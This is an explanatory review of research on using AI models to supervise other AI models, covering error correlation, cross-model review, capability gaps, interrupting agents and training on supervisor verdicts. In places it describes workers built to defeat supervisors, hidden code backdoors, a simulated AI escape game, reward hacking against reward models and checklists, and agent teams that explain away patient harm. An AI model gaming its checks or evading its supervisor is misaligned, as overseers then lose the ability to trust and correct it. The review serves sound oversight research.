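Using probes to read the models' activations, instead of relying on their yes/no answers, reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes. Shared errors fell because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

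### A test with contradictory claims

Measuring the errors two models share normally requires knowing the correct answers, but contradictions can reveal some of these errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is false.

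The test cannot detect a shared error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent and look the same as correct ones. Suppose the models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the test finds 6 shared errors and misses 4. More unlabelled verdicts would not help, because the same verdicts would be correct if the other claim in each pair were the true one.

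With the models' ordinary yes/no answers, the test found 71% to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. These figures were high partly because the models said yes too readily and so often contradicted themselves. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for that, the range was 30% to 78%. A model trained to be consistent would contradict itself less often, so the test would find fewer of its errors even if it made just as many. The test also requires a valid opposite for every claim. If both claims in a pair are true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

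In three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, and the test could prove an error in only 2% to 11%. The test can therefore show that two models share errors, but a good result doesn't show that their agreement is reliable.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Using several supervisors raises the same problem. For a panel of *k* models with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent votes it is worth is roughly

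*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation among the models was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The best single model matched or beat the panel on all three datasets.

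In this experiment, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible minority answers. But a separate test, in which the models chose the better of two responses, gave a similar estimate of 2.0 votes.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data in online shops, used a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt. Because the judges' errors were correlated, their 21 votes were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a family was more useful than adding a prompt. The panel still outperformed every individual judge. In Ghafouri's clinical experiment, a majority vote also did slightly better than the average supervisor.

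The number of effective votes is an average over all cases, so it may not reflect an important improvement. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven judges with a signal from a separate verification procedure. The number of effective votes did not measurably change, but accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points on cases where the judges had split 4–3. Since the extra check can change the outcome only when the vote is close, a system can save money by running it only on those cases.

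### Reviews by the same model and a different one

Song tested whether a different model finds errors that the worker's own model misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, using Claude and three models from other developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

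One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude in separate new sessions found 64 (42.7%). Song ran each kind of review three times, and every pair of one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review (44.7% to 56.7%) found more errors than any pair of Claude reviews (30.0% to 42.7%).

GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 items for which Song could compare the two pairings, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and one review by each model found 82, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment therefore supports adding GPT-5.4, but it doesn't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a stronger reviewer.

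Using a new session did little to change which errors Claude found. Of the errors found by either of two reviews, both found about 60% when one review took place in the original session and the other in a new one. This overlap was 52% for two reviews in new sessions and 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4. Claude did worse when asked to review its work a second time in the original session, with an F1 of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% in a new session. No other condition differed significantly from a new session.

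Which reviewer did better depended on the material. The table shows F1 scores. Claude did not see the original request, so the last column is the closest comparison.

| Material | Claude, new session | GPT-5.4, with the request | GPT-5.4, without the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| Technical tutorials | 24.5% | 42.1% | 40.7% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 15.4% | 25.8% |

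On tutorials, all six conditions with a different model did better than all four with Claude. On code, Claude did better than GPT-5.4 with the request because it raised fewer false flags. Claude found 36.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 40.0%, but 46.9% of Claude's flags matched a planted error, compared with 35.6% of GPT-5.4's. Some of the unmatched flags may have identified real defects that nobody had planted. The different models also raised a new kind of false flag, caused by gaps in their own knowledge. These made up about 9% of their false flags, and in most of them the model claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist.

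Withholding the request from the reviewer changed overall F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song suggests that a reviewer without the requirements has to judge the work on its own merits, but did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash falls to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. Many of the planted errors were factual mistakes or contradictions, which a reviewer can notice without the request, rather than violated requirements, which it can't.

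The design could have exaggerated the benefit of a second model in several ways. A program decided whether each flag matched a planted error, partly by comparing the flag's wording with a Korean description of the error. In the run behind the main result, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct flags. Nobody checked the matches by hand. GPT-5.4 also ran in a tool that could read files, and Song has no record of which files were available to it.

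The planted errors could have had the opposite effect. Claude inserted them on purpose, so they were not necessarily mistakes that it would make and then overlook. A second model might have a larger advantage in finding errors that a worker makes naturally.

### Preference for familiar answers

Supervisors are also more likely to accept wrong answers that resemble their own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine datasets and check one another's answers. They measured a supervisor's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all the worker's answers that are right. If a worker is right 60% of the time, and its supervisor accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, then 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. Accuracy would improve by roughly this much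 if the worker tried again until the supervisor accepted an answer.

Gains were largest when the worker and supervisor came from different families, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Even among pairs from different families, supervisors accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions tended to be similar.

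One reason may be that strong models already check their work while solving a problem, so the errors that remain are ones the same model has already missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

Differences in worker strength also confound the comparison between families. When the strongest model checks itself, it is checking the strongest worker, but workers from other families are weaker on average. Weaker workers make more errors, and those errors are easier to detect. Part of the apparent benefit of using another family may therefore come from checking weaker workers. This could help explain why Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit than Gorbett and colleagues did, although family could also matter more when a model judges another model's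 text.

Researchers have also studied self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own outputs higher than they deserve. *UDA* (2025) compared models' scores for their own answers with the scores other models gave, and found differences from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that simple comparisons can mistake quality for bias, because a model that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing a model's scores for its own answers with independent judgements of the same answers.

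Bias can also come from what a supervisor is told about the author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having models judge selections instead of generated text. When the models did not know who had made a selection, they no longer preferred their own. They gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Leaving out the author's identity is an easy precaution, but it would not stop a supervisor from making the same mistakes as the worker.

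### Does a good solver make a good reviewer?

Models that solve more problems usually judge answers better, but two equally good solvers can differ greatly as reviewers. Bui and Mai tested two models that had each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Both then reviewed answers by a third model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and could replace them.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
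|---|---|---|
| Correct when answering alone | 803 | 803 |
| Correct answers before review | 786 | 786 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 98 | 93 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 122 | 66 |
| Correct answers after review | 762 | 813 |

Haiku 4.5 corrected slightly more errors but did more harm than good, because it changed 122 correct answers to wrong ones. Testing how well each model solves the questions alone could not have revealed this difference.

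Bui and Mai repeated the comparison with each of four models as the worker. Accuracy was 2.94 percentage points higher when they selected the reviewer by the accuracy of the answers after review than when they selected it by its accuracy working alone. For two of the four workers, it was better to keep the original answers without review. The questions came from a set on which models often disagree, so the benefit may be smaller on ordinary questions.

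The gain from choosing well also depends on how different the options are. In another test, Bui and Mai gave one small model three sets of instructions for reviewing numerical reports. All three were right only about a third of the time, and the better way of choosing between them gave no measurable gain.

### When the worker is stronger

A supervisor's detection rate can fall sharply when the worker is stronger. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Qwen2.5 72B caught 68% of the mathematical errors made by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those made by the stronger Qwen3 32B. Almost every supervisor showed the same pattern. Weak workers often contradicted themselves, while strong workers tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

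Supervisors that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers to problems of medium difficulty, but greater capability helped little on hard problems. Supervisors often solved the problem themselves and compared the answers. On hard problems, 39% of their rejections of correct answers involved a mistake in the supervisor's own solution.

A weaker supervisor sometimes did as well as a stronger one, but mostly where neither helped much. The small Qwen2.5 7B came close to GPT-4o on very easy problems, very hard problems and answers from strong workers. In those cases, even GPT-4o raised the share of correct answers by about 10 points at most. A strong supervisor helped more when the worker was weaker. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o's checks reduced the gap between Gemma 2 9B and the larger Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

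*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more favorable result for weaker supervisors. Three models wrote solutions to very difficult mathematical problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. They judged more of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. However, a supervisor that accepted every step would be right about exactly the steps the worker had written correctly, so the result shows that the models did better than accepting everything, which is a low standard for a supervisor.

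### Peers on two sets of questions

Whether a peer is good enough also depends on the cause of the error. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second model to measure the perplexity of a worker's answer. The second model processes the question and the answer and assigns a probability to each token of the answer. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, so it is 2 if every token has a probability of 50% and 100 if every token has a probability of 1%. A high value suggests that the answer is wrong.

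On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the worker's own uncertainty. The size of the accuracy gap between the two models made no measurable difference. Some of the best results came from models of similar size in different families, such as Qwen2.5 7B checking OLMo 3 7B, with an AUROC of 0.90. Those two models still differed in ability, with Qwen answering 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo 56%.

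On TriviaQA, where models answer factual questions in their own words, a more accurate supervisor did help. With the supporting text available, the average AUROC was 0.78 for pairs with a large accuracy gap and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. Two models of similar ability may lack the same facts. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B, which was almost equally accurate, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, while using Mistral's own uncertainty to detect its errors gave an AUROC of 0.85.

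Gorbett and Jana did not test any supervisor less accurate than its worker, so their experiment supports using a similarly capable model for some kinds of question but does not show whether a weaker one would work.

How the second model checks the answer also matters. On MMLU, asking it whether the answer was right gave an AUROC of only 0.52, while having it answer the question independently and comparing the two answers gave 0.76. On arithmetic word problems, comparing answers gave 0.90 and perplexity only 0.62. These models were small, and stronger ones may be better at judging answers directly.

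### Supervision across a capability gap

The worker may also be trying to avoid detection. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between a supervisor and a worker instructed to defeat it. They rated each model with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the supervisor's score in a game is *E*ₛ and the worker's is *E*ᵥᵥ, the supervisor's chance of winning is

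1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ᵥᵥ − *E*ₛ)/400)).

A supervisor 400 points below the worker would win one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with general ratings, which are based on which models' answers people prefer, to see how much general capability helped each side.

| Game | Supervisor's task | Who benefits from greater general capability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
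|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group discussion | Both, but the supervisor more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | The supervisor | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault placed in a program | Both, but the worker more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent a simulated AI from escaping | The supervisor | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely better than guessing, since a judge that picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the code game, more capable workers won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, not because they were better at hiding the ones that did.

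Engels and colleagues estimated the success rates for a chain of supervisors from the results of individual games. In such a chain, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose supervisor and worker have equal chances when their general ratings are equal, and a point of general rating is worth a point in the game. A single step to a model rated 400 points higher then succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 5.8% together, so the extra step lowers the chance of success.

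If the supervisor has a 400-point advantage in the game, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two smaller steps each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. A chain of supervisors therefore helps only when the task is easier for the supervisor than for the worker.

The models date from 2025 or earlier and played roles in simplified games. The estimates also assume the trends continue beyond the models tested. These estimates are better evidence that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task than they are of how often a real supervisor would succeed.

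### What to measure before choosing

The most direct test of a supervisor uses real outputs from the worker it will check. If people determine which outputs in a sample are wrong, they can calculate each candidate's detection rate and false-alarm rate for that worker. Multiplying the worker's error rate by the share of its errors that the supervisor misses gives the rate of shared errors, without the need to estimate a correlation.

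The sample has to contain enough wrong outputs to estimate the supervisor's detection rate precisely. If a supervisor catches 18 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 68% to 99%. With a worker that is wrong 2% of the time, finding even 20 errors takes about 1,000 outputs. The test also needs repeating when the worker changes, since a better worker may make errors that are harder to detect.

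A second supervisor should be judged mainly by how many errors it catches that the current one misses. Suppose the current supervisor catches 80 of 100 errors. One candidate also catches 80, including 5 of the 20 that the current supervisor misses. Another catches only 65, but these include 10 of the 20. The candidate that catches 65 is the better addition, provided that it doesn't raise too many extra false alarms. Running the current supervisor again is a useful comparison, because any second review is likely to find something new.

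Ranking candidates takes less labelling than measuring their accuracy, because cases where they all give the same answer cannot change the ranking. In Bui and Mai's experiment with 700 multiple-choice questions, checking the most informative disagreements first identified a candidate within one percentage point of the best after about 223 questions. Checking in random order took 599.

A ranking does not show whether the best candidate is good enough. In the Singapore reports, checking the five disagreements was enough to show that the two ways of choosing a figure were equally accurate. But finding that each was right in only 8 of the 48 reports required checking the other 43. Checking only the disagreements saves labelling, but measuring accuracy also requires checking a random sample of the agreements.

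## What happens after a flag: correction, interruption and training

A flag has no effect until someone acts on it by rejecting the output, correcting it, stopping the worker or using the verdict in training. Each of these actions can do harm as well as good. In some experiments, acting on an accurate supervisor's flags made results much worse.

### When a flag is worth acting on

OpenAI designed its automatic code reviewer around a trade-off between the value of right flags and the cost of wrong ones, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *B* the harm avoided by acting on a right flag, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong one, and *V* the cost of checking any flag. Acting is worthwhile if

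*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *V*.

Suppose a missed bug causes ten hours of work, a false alarm wastes one hour, and checking a flag takes half an hour. Acting on a flag then saves time on average if *p* is above 1.5/11, or about 14%. At the 27% precision in the earlier example, each flag would save about an hour and a half on average. If a missed bug caused only two hours of work, the same flags would waste time. A flag about a typing error that takes ten minutes to deal with isn't worth half an hour of checking, even if the flag is certainly right.

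The rule assumes that acting on a correct flag always removes the error. If it removed the error only half the time, the average time saved in the example would fall from an hour and a half to about seven minutes.

False alarms also do harm later, because people stop reading comments from a reviewer that is often wrong. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted that their reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, or 46% when the company's Codex agent had written all of the code. These percentages don't measure precision, since an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

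### Rejecting a decision and correcting it

The simplest response to a flag is to tell the worker to try again. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared this with giving a specific correction, using real hospital admissions and published teaching cases. At each checkpoint, the worker received the latest test results and decided on further tests, treatment and discharge, but its answers did not affect any real patient's care.

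A judging model, Qwen3.8 27B, looked for the first unacceptable or potentially harmful decision in each case. Chen and colleagues then continued the case from that point, giving the worker no feedback, a bare instruction to reconsider because its decision had not been accepted, or a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason. A model drafted the corrections from the evidence available at the time of the error.

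Annotators with clinical backgrounds labelled the results for 150 of these errors, and senior physicians settled their larger disagreements. Qwen3.8 27B also labelled a set of 236 errors, all from one hospital. An error counts as resolved if it was gone at the next checkpoint. New potential harm means that an unrelated problem with moderate or severe potential harm appeared within two checkpoints.

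| Feedback | Resolved, clinicians' labels | New potential harm, clinicians' labels | Resolved, model's labels | New potential harm, model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Specific correction | 73.6% | 30.2% | 86.2% | 45.1% |

Rejecting the worker's output without saying what was wrong resolved hardly more errors than giving no feedback. Corrections written in ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of errors by the clinicians' labels, about as many as structured corrections did.

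By the same labels, corrections resolved the error about 49 more times per 100 than rejections did, but new potential harm also followed them about 10 more times per 100 (95% confidence interval 2 to 19). Safe recovery followed 39.6% of corrections, meaning that the error was gone, the next decision was defensible and no new potential harm appeared within two checkpoints.

The clinicians judged that only 9% of the corrections introduced a new risk. Chen and colleagues suspect that workers kept following a correction after new test results made it outdated. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a rejection. By a rough calculation, such claims would account for about a third of the increase in new harm, so most of the increase has some other cause.

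The figures for harm are less certain than those for resolved errors. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions and agreed only slightly more than chance on which were potentially harmful. The judging model also rated 50.0% of all the decisions in the study as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinicians' labels. On the teaching cases, the rate of new harm under the model's labels was practically the same with a correction (68.2%) as with no feedback (67.9%).

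The clinicians confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 flagged decisions, so many of the corrections responded to doubtful flags. The differences between corrections and rejections were similar among the 84 confirmed errors. Corrections resolved the error more often, by 54 points, but also introduced new harm more often, by 11 points.

### Interrupting an agent at work

A supervisor can also stop an action before it takes effect. OpenAI released such a feature for its Codex coding agent in April 2026. When Codex tries to act outside its restricted environment, a separate agent approves or denies the action, a decision that previously required the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

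Interruptions can rescue a failing run, but they can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Let *q* be the share of runs that fail without a supervisor, *r* the share of those that interruption rescues, and *u* the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

*qr* − (1 − *q*)*u*,

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *u*/(*r* + *u*). Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use this condition to explain why an accurate supervisor can do damage. They trained a small model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. On tasks it had not seen, it reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning that failure was likely.

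On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the agent MiniMax M2.1 answered 64% correctly by itself and at most 38.5% with the supervisor. Another agent, GLM 4.7, stayed at 70% with the best of the four settings. Increasing the supervisor from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters did not make its predictions more accurate, and Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even perfect predictions would have added only 4 to 8 points.

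Interruption helped on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen3 8B failed 89% of the time. Interruptions rescued about 12% of the failing runs and ruined about 56% of the successful ones. With those rates, interruption helps when the failure rate is above 0.56/0.68, or 82%, as it was here. The expected gain was almost 5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the warning.

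The rates of rescue and ruin do not carry over from one task to another. If Qwen3 8B's rates on ALFWorld had also applied to HotPotQA, where it failed 43% of the time, interruption would have lowered performance by 27 points. The actual drop was 2 to 7 points, depending on the setting. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a 50-task pilot before any deployment. If most runs fail, though, the pilot will have few successes from which to estimate how often the supervisor would ruin one.

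### Measuring how much damage a supervisor prevents

A run that succeeds after an interruption might have succeeded anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured the effect of the supervisor's action by replaying runs from the same point with and without it. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. A program checked the final state of the shop, so the score did not depend on a judging model.

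Canale and Soulis gave the supervisor the run so far and each irreversible action before it took effect, but did not tell it whether the run would fail. The supervisor could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another. After a replacement, they had the original agent continue alone five times, and they compared this with five continuations from the agent's own original action. The supervisor's effect is the difference between the two success rates, and the net score deducts 5 points for every interruption.

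This comparison matters because agents often recover without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps with the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the comparison, researchers could have attributed those successes to a supervisor.

The test had 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Gain in success on failing runs | False alarms on successful runs | Net score over all runs |
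|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

All five supervisors interrupted nearly every failing run, but none raised the success rate on those runs by as much as half. They detected failures at almost the same rate and differed mostly in what they did next. GPT-6.1 Sol is the clearest example. When Canale and Soulis showed it the complete failed runs and asked for one replacement action, its answers raised success by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points when it supervised live. In live runs it tended to interrupt early and make the agent read a document or an order, after which the agent could still make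 the same mistake. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference between the two roles.

The false alarms changed the success rate on successful runs by less than one point, whereas Vasudev and colleagues found large losses. The difference may be partly due to how Canale and Soulis selected runs. They kept a successful run only if it succeeded in at least 80% of replays, so an unnecessary action was unlikely to make it fail.

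The net scores also depend on the mix of runs, 71% of which were heading for failure. If only 5% were, and false alarms did no harm beyond the 5-point penalty, Gemini 3.8 Flash's net score would be about 1.7 points and GPT-6 Luna's would be slightly below zero. The false-alarm rates behind this calculation are imprecise because they come from only 25 successful runs.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, was statistically tied for first place. It had also produced 41 of the 62 failing runs, so it was mostly supervising itself. In this setting, a supervisor could evidently notice that something was wrong even when it was the same model as the worker. The result comes from one simulated business and small worker models. Canale and Soulis could not test it on a stronger worker because they could not collect enough repeatable failures from one.

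### Who is responsible for acting

Supervision can also fail because nobody considers a problem theirs to fix. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. The agents were asked to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible on the 100 test patients, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Catching 95% of the 28 cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. With $500 for each of the others, the average would be at least $1,445.

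Each team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

Having agents check one another's work did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried review by separate reviewers, by other coders, and by the manager. In every version, a coder could finish a part only after the reviewer approved it. Repeating all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably work either, nor did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

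Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more, although the effect was uneven in two of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. With all five models, this combination brought the teams to the level of a single agent.

The run records suggest that teams did worse because their agents were less likely to try the finished program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across all models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. After adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and attempted a fix, the difference fell to 4 points. The same adjustment reduced the advantage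 of teams with a safety lead over ordinary teams from 26 points to 6. It barely changed the benefit of the written specification, which probably works by making each agent more cautious.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. The analysis is correlational, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the agents' behaviour after being told how each run had ended. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The safety lead and specification again worked best, though with Opus 4.6 they left a gap of 8 points. In practice, a supervisor's flags should go to someone who can change the whole output, since an agent in charge of one part may do nothing about a problem elsewhere.

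### Picking the best of many outputs

A system can avoid interrupting the worker by having it produce several complete outputs and keeping the one the supervisor scores highest. How much this helps depends on how closely the scores match the outputs' actual quality.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work this out under simple assumptions. Quality and scores both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is *ρ*. The true quality *G* of an output with score *P* can then be written as

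*G* = *ρP* + noise,

where the noise is unrelated to the score and averages zero. Choosing the output with the highest score therefore says nothing about its noise, and the expected quality of the chosen output is *ρ* times the expected highest score. With a correlation of 0.5, selection yields exactly half the gain that a perfect supervisor would give. The table shows the expected gain over a single output, in standard deviations of quality.

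| Outputs to choose from | Perfect supervisor | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The imperfect supervisor would need nearly 600 outputs to match what the perfect one achieves with ten.

Real supervisors can do better or worse than this model predicts. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's tests, models wrote short programs and a judging model chose among 32 of them. The judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, but it achieved 74% of the possible gain, because selection depends on recognising the best outputs and the judge was fairly good at that. In a simulation with much simpler programs, a trained scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the possible gain when it chose among 4,096.

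Choosing from more candidates can even make the result worse. In the smallest simulation, the quality of the chosen program peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell, while the scores kept rising. The formula cannot produce this fall because it treats the supervisor's mistakes as random. A real supervisor may consistently overrate some feature of an output, and a search through thousands of candidates is likely to find the ones with the most of it. This can happen even if the model writing the candidates isn't trying to deceive the supervisor. When Reddy M and Karmakar told a model to write programs that would persuade the judge, the programs' scores did not rise, but the judge already greatly overrated some programs written without that instruction.

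### Training on a supervisor's verdicts

Training repeats this selection many times and also changes what the worker produces. In a typical method, the worker writes several outputs for each task, the supervisor scores them, and the training program adjusts the worker to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the supervisor overrates long answers, the worker learns to write long answers. Training does not discourage errors that no check covers.

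Researchers knew this problem from reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers and then score new answers during training. In 2023, Gao and colleagues showed that when a worker trains against a fixed reward model, its scores keep rising while the true quality of its answers peaks and then falls. Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the effect with programs whose real quality they could measure by running them. The reward model's scores rose while the programs' real results fell by 90%. Updating the reward model with real results for a tenth of the outputs made the worker's final results about six times as good as with a fixed reward model. Updating it with another judging model's verdicts, at the same cost, helped less.

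Training against a supervisor can also make the supervisor less useful. Suppose a worker makes 100 errors, of which the supervisor catches 90. If training removes 80 of those 90 and none of the other 10, the worker now makes only 20 errors. But the supervisor catches only 10 of them, so its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 50%. The drop in flags would therefore exaggerate the worker's improvement.

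Trębacz and colleagues recommend separate supervisors for training and for review. A supervisor used in training can raise more false alarms, since no developer has to read them, and it can be given extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to infer what the developer wanted. They also warn that a worker trained too hard on its supervisor's feedback may become overly cautious or adopt a style that frustrates users. OpenAI's worker and reviewer are versions of the same model, so the company watches for signs that the worker is learning to get past the reviewer. It had found none by December 2025, but its evidence was indirect, such as a comparison of how often the reviewer found problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in human code.

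### Checklist scores as rewards

Checklists give the supervisor a more definite standard, but a worker can learn to satisfy a checklist too. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to write fiction with a fixed checklist as the reward. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the untrained model's stories did not consistently improve.

Their alternative had the supervisor, a frozen copy of the original model, compare stories in pairs instead of scoring each one. A story's reward on a criterion was the share of comparisons it won, so a story that beat five of seven others got 5/7. The method also introduced the criteria one at a time, every 100 training steps. The newest criterion always had half of the total weight and the earlier ones shared the rest, so the worker got a new target before it could exploit the old one for long.

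The worker trained this way kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. On one fiction test, it won 73.9% of comparisons with the untrained model, while a worker trained with a fixed checklist won 57.5%. The advantage was much smaller on another writing test, where the two trained workers scored 80.9 and 80.3. A model judged the first test, but human readers had also preferred the new stories to the untrained model's.

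The method also raised scores on the medical test HealthBench by 14.6% over the untrained model, more than training with a separate checklist for each question did. But HealthBench also scores answers with checklists, which often miss planted medical errors, so a higher score does not show that the answers contain fewer dangerous mistakes.

Another way to keep the reward accurate is to check the supervisor's flags. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic together with the worker. The critic reads an output and names the one thing most likely to be wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input that a program can't handle. An external validator then checks that point. The critic gets the reward if the error is real, and the worker gets it if the flag was a false alarm. As the worker improves, the critic has to find new weaknesses.

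Wu and colleagues tested this on eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3 8B, with a program that checked facts against Wikipedia as the validator.

| Training method | Share of facts that were correct | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 22.5 | 12.0 | — |
| Fixed reward model | 72.3% | 23.3 | 8.9 | — |
| Checking every fact | 86.7% | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
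| Checking the critic's choice | 88.9% | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

Checking only what the critic chose took less than a fifth as many checks as checking every fact. It produced slightly fewer errors, but also slightly fewer correct facts. The same fact-checking program supplied the reward and the final score, so the results would not reveal any mistakes the worker had learned to get past it. In programming, where the critic proposed test cases, the method had the highest average score of those compared, using 9% of the competing methods' training data.

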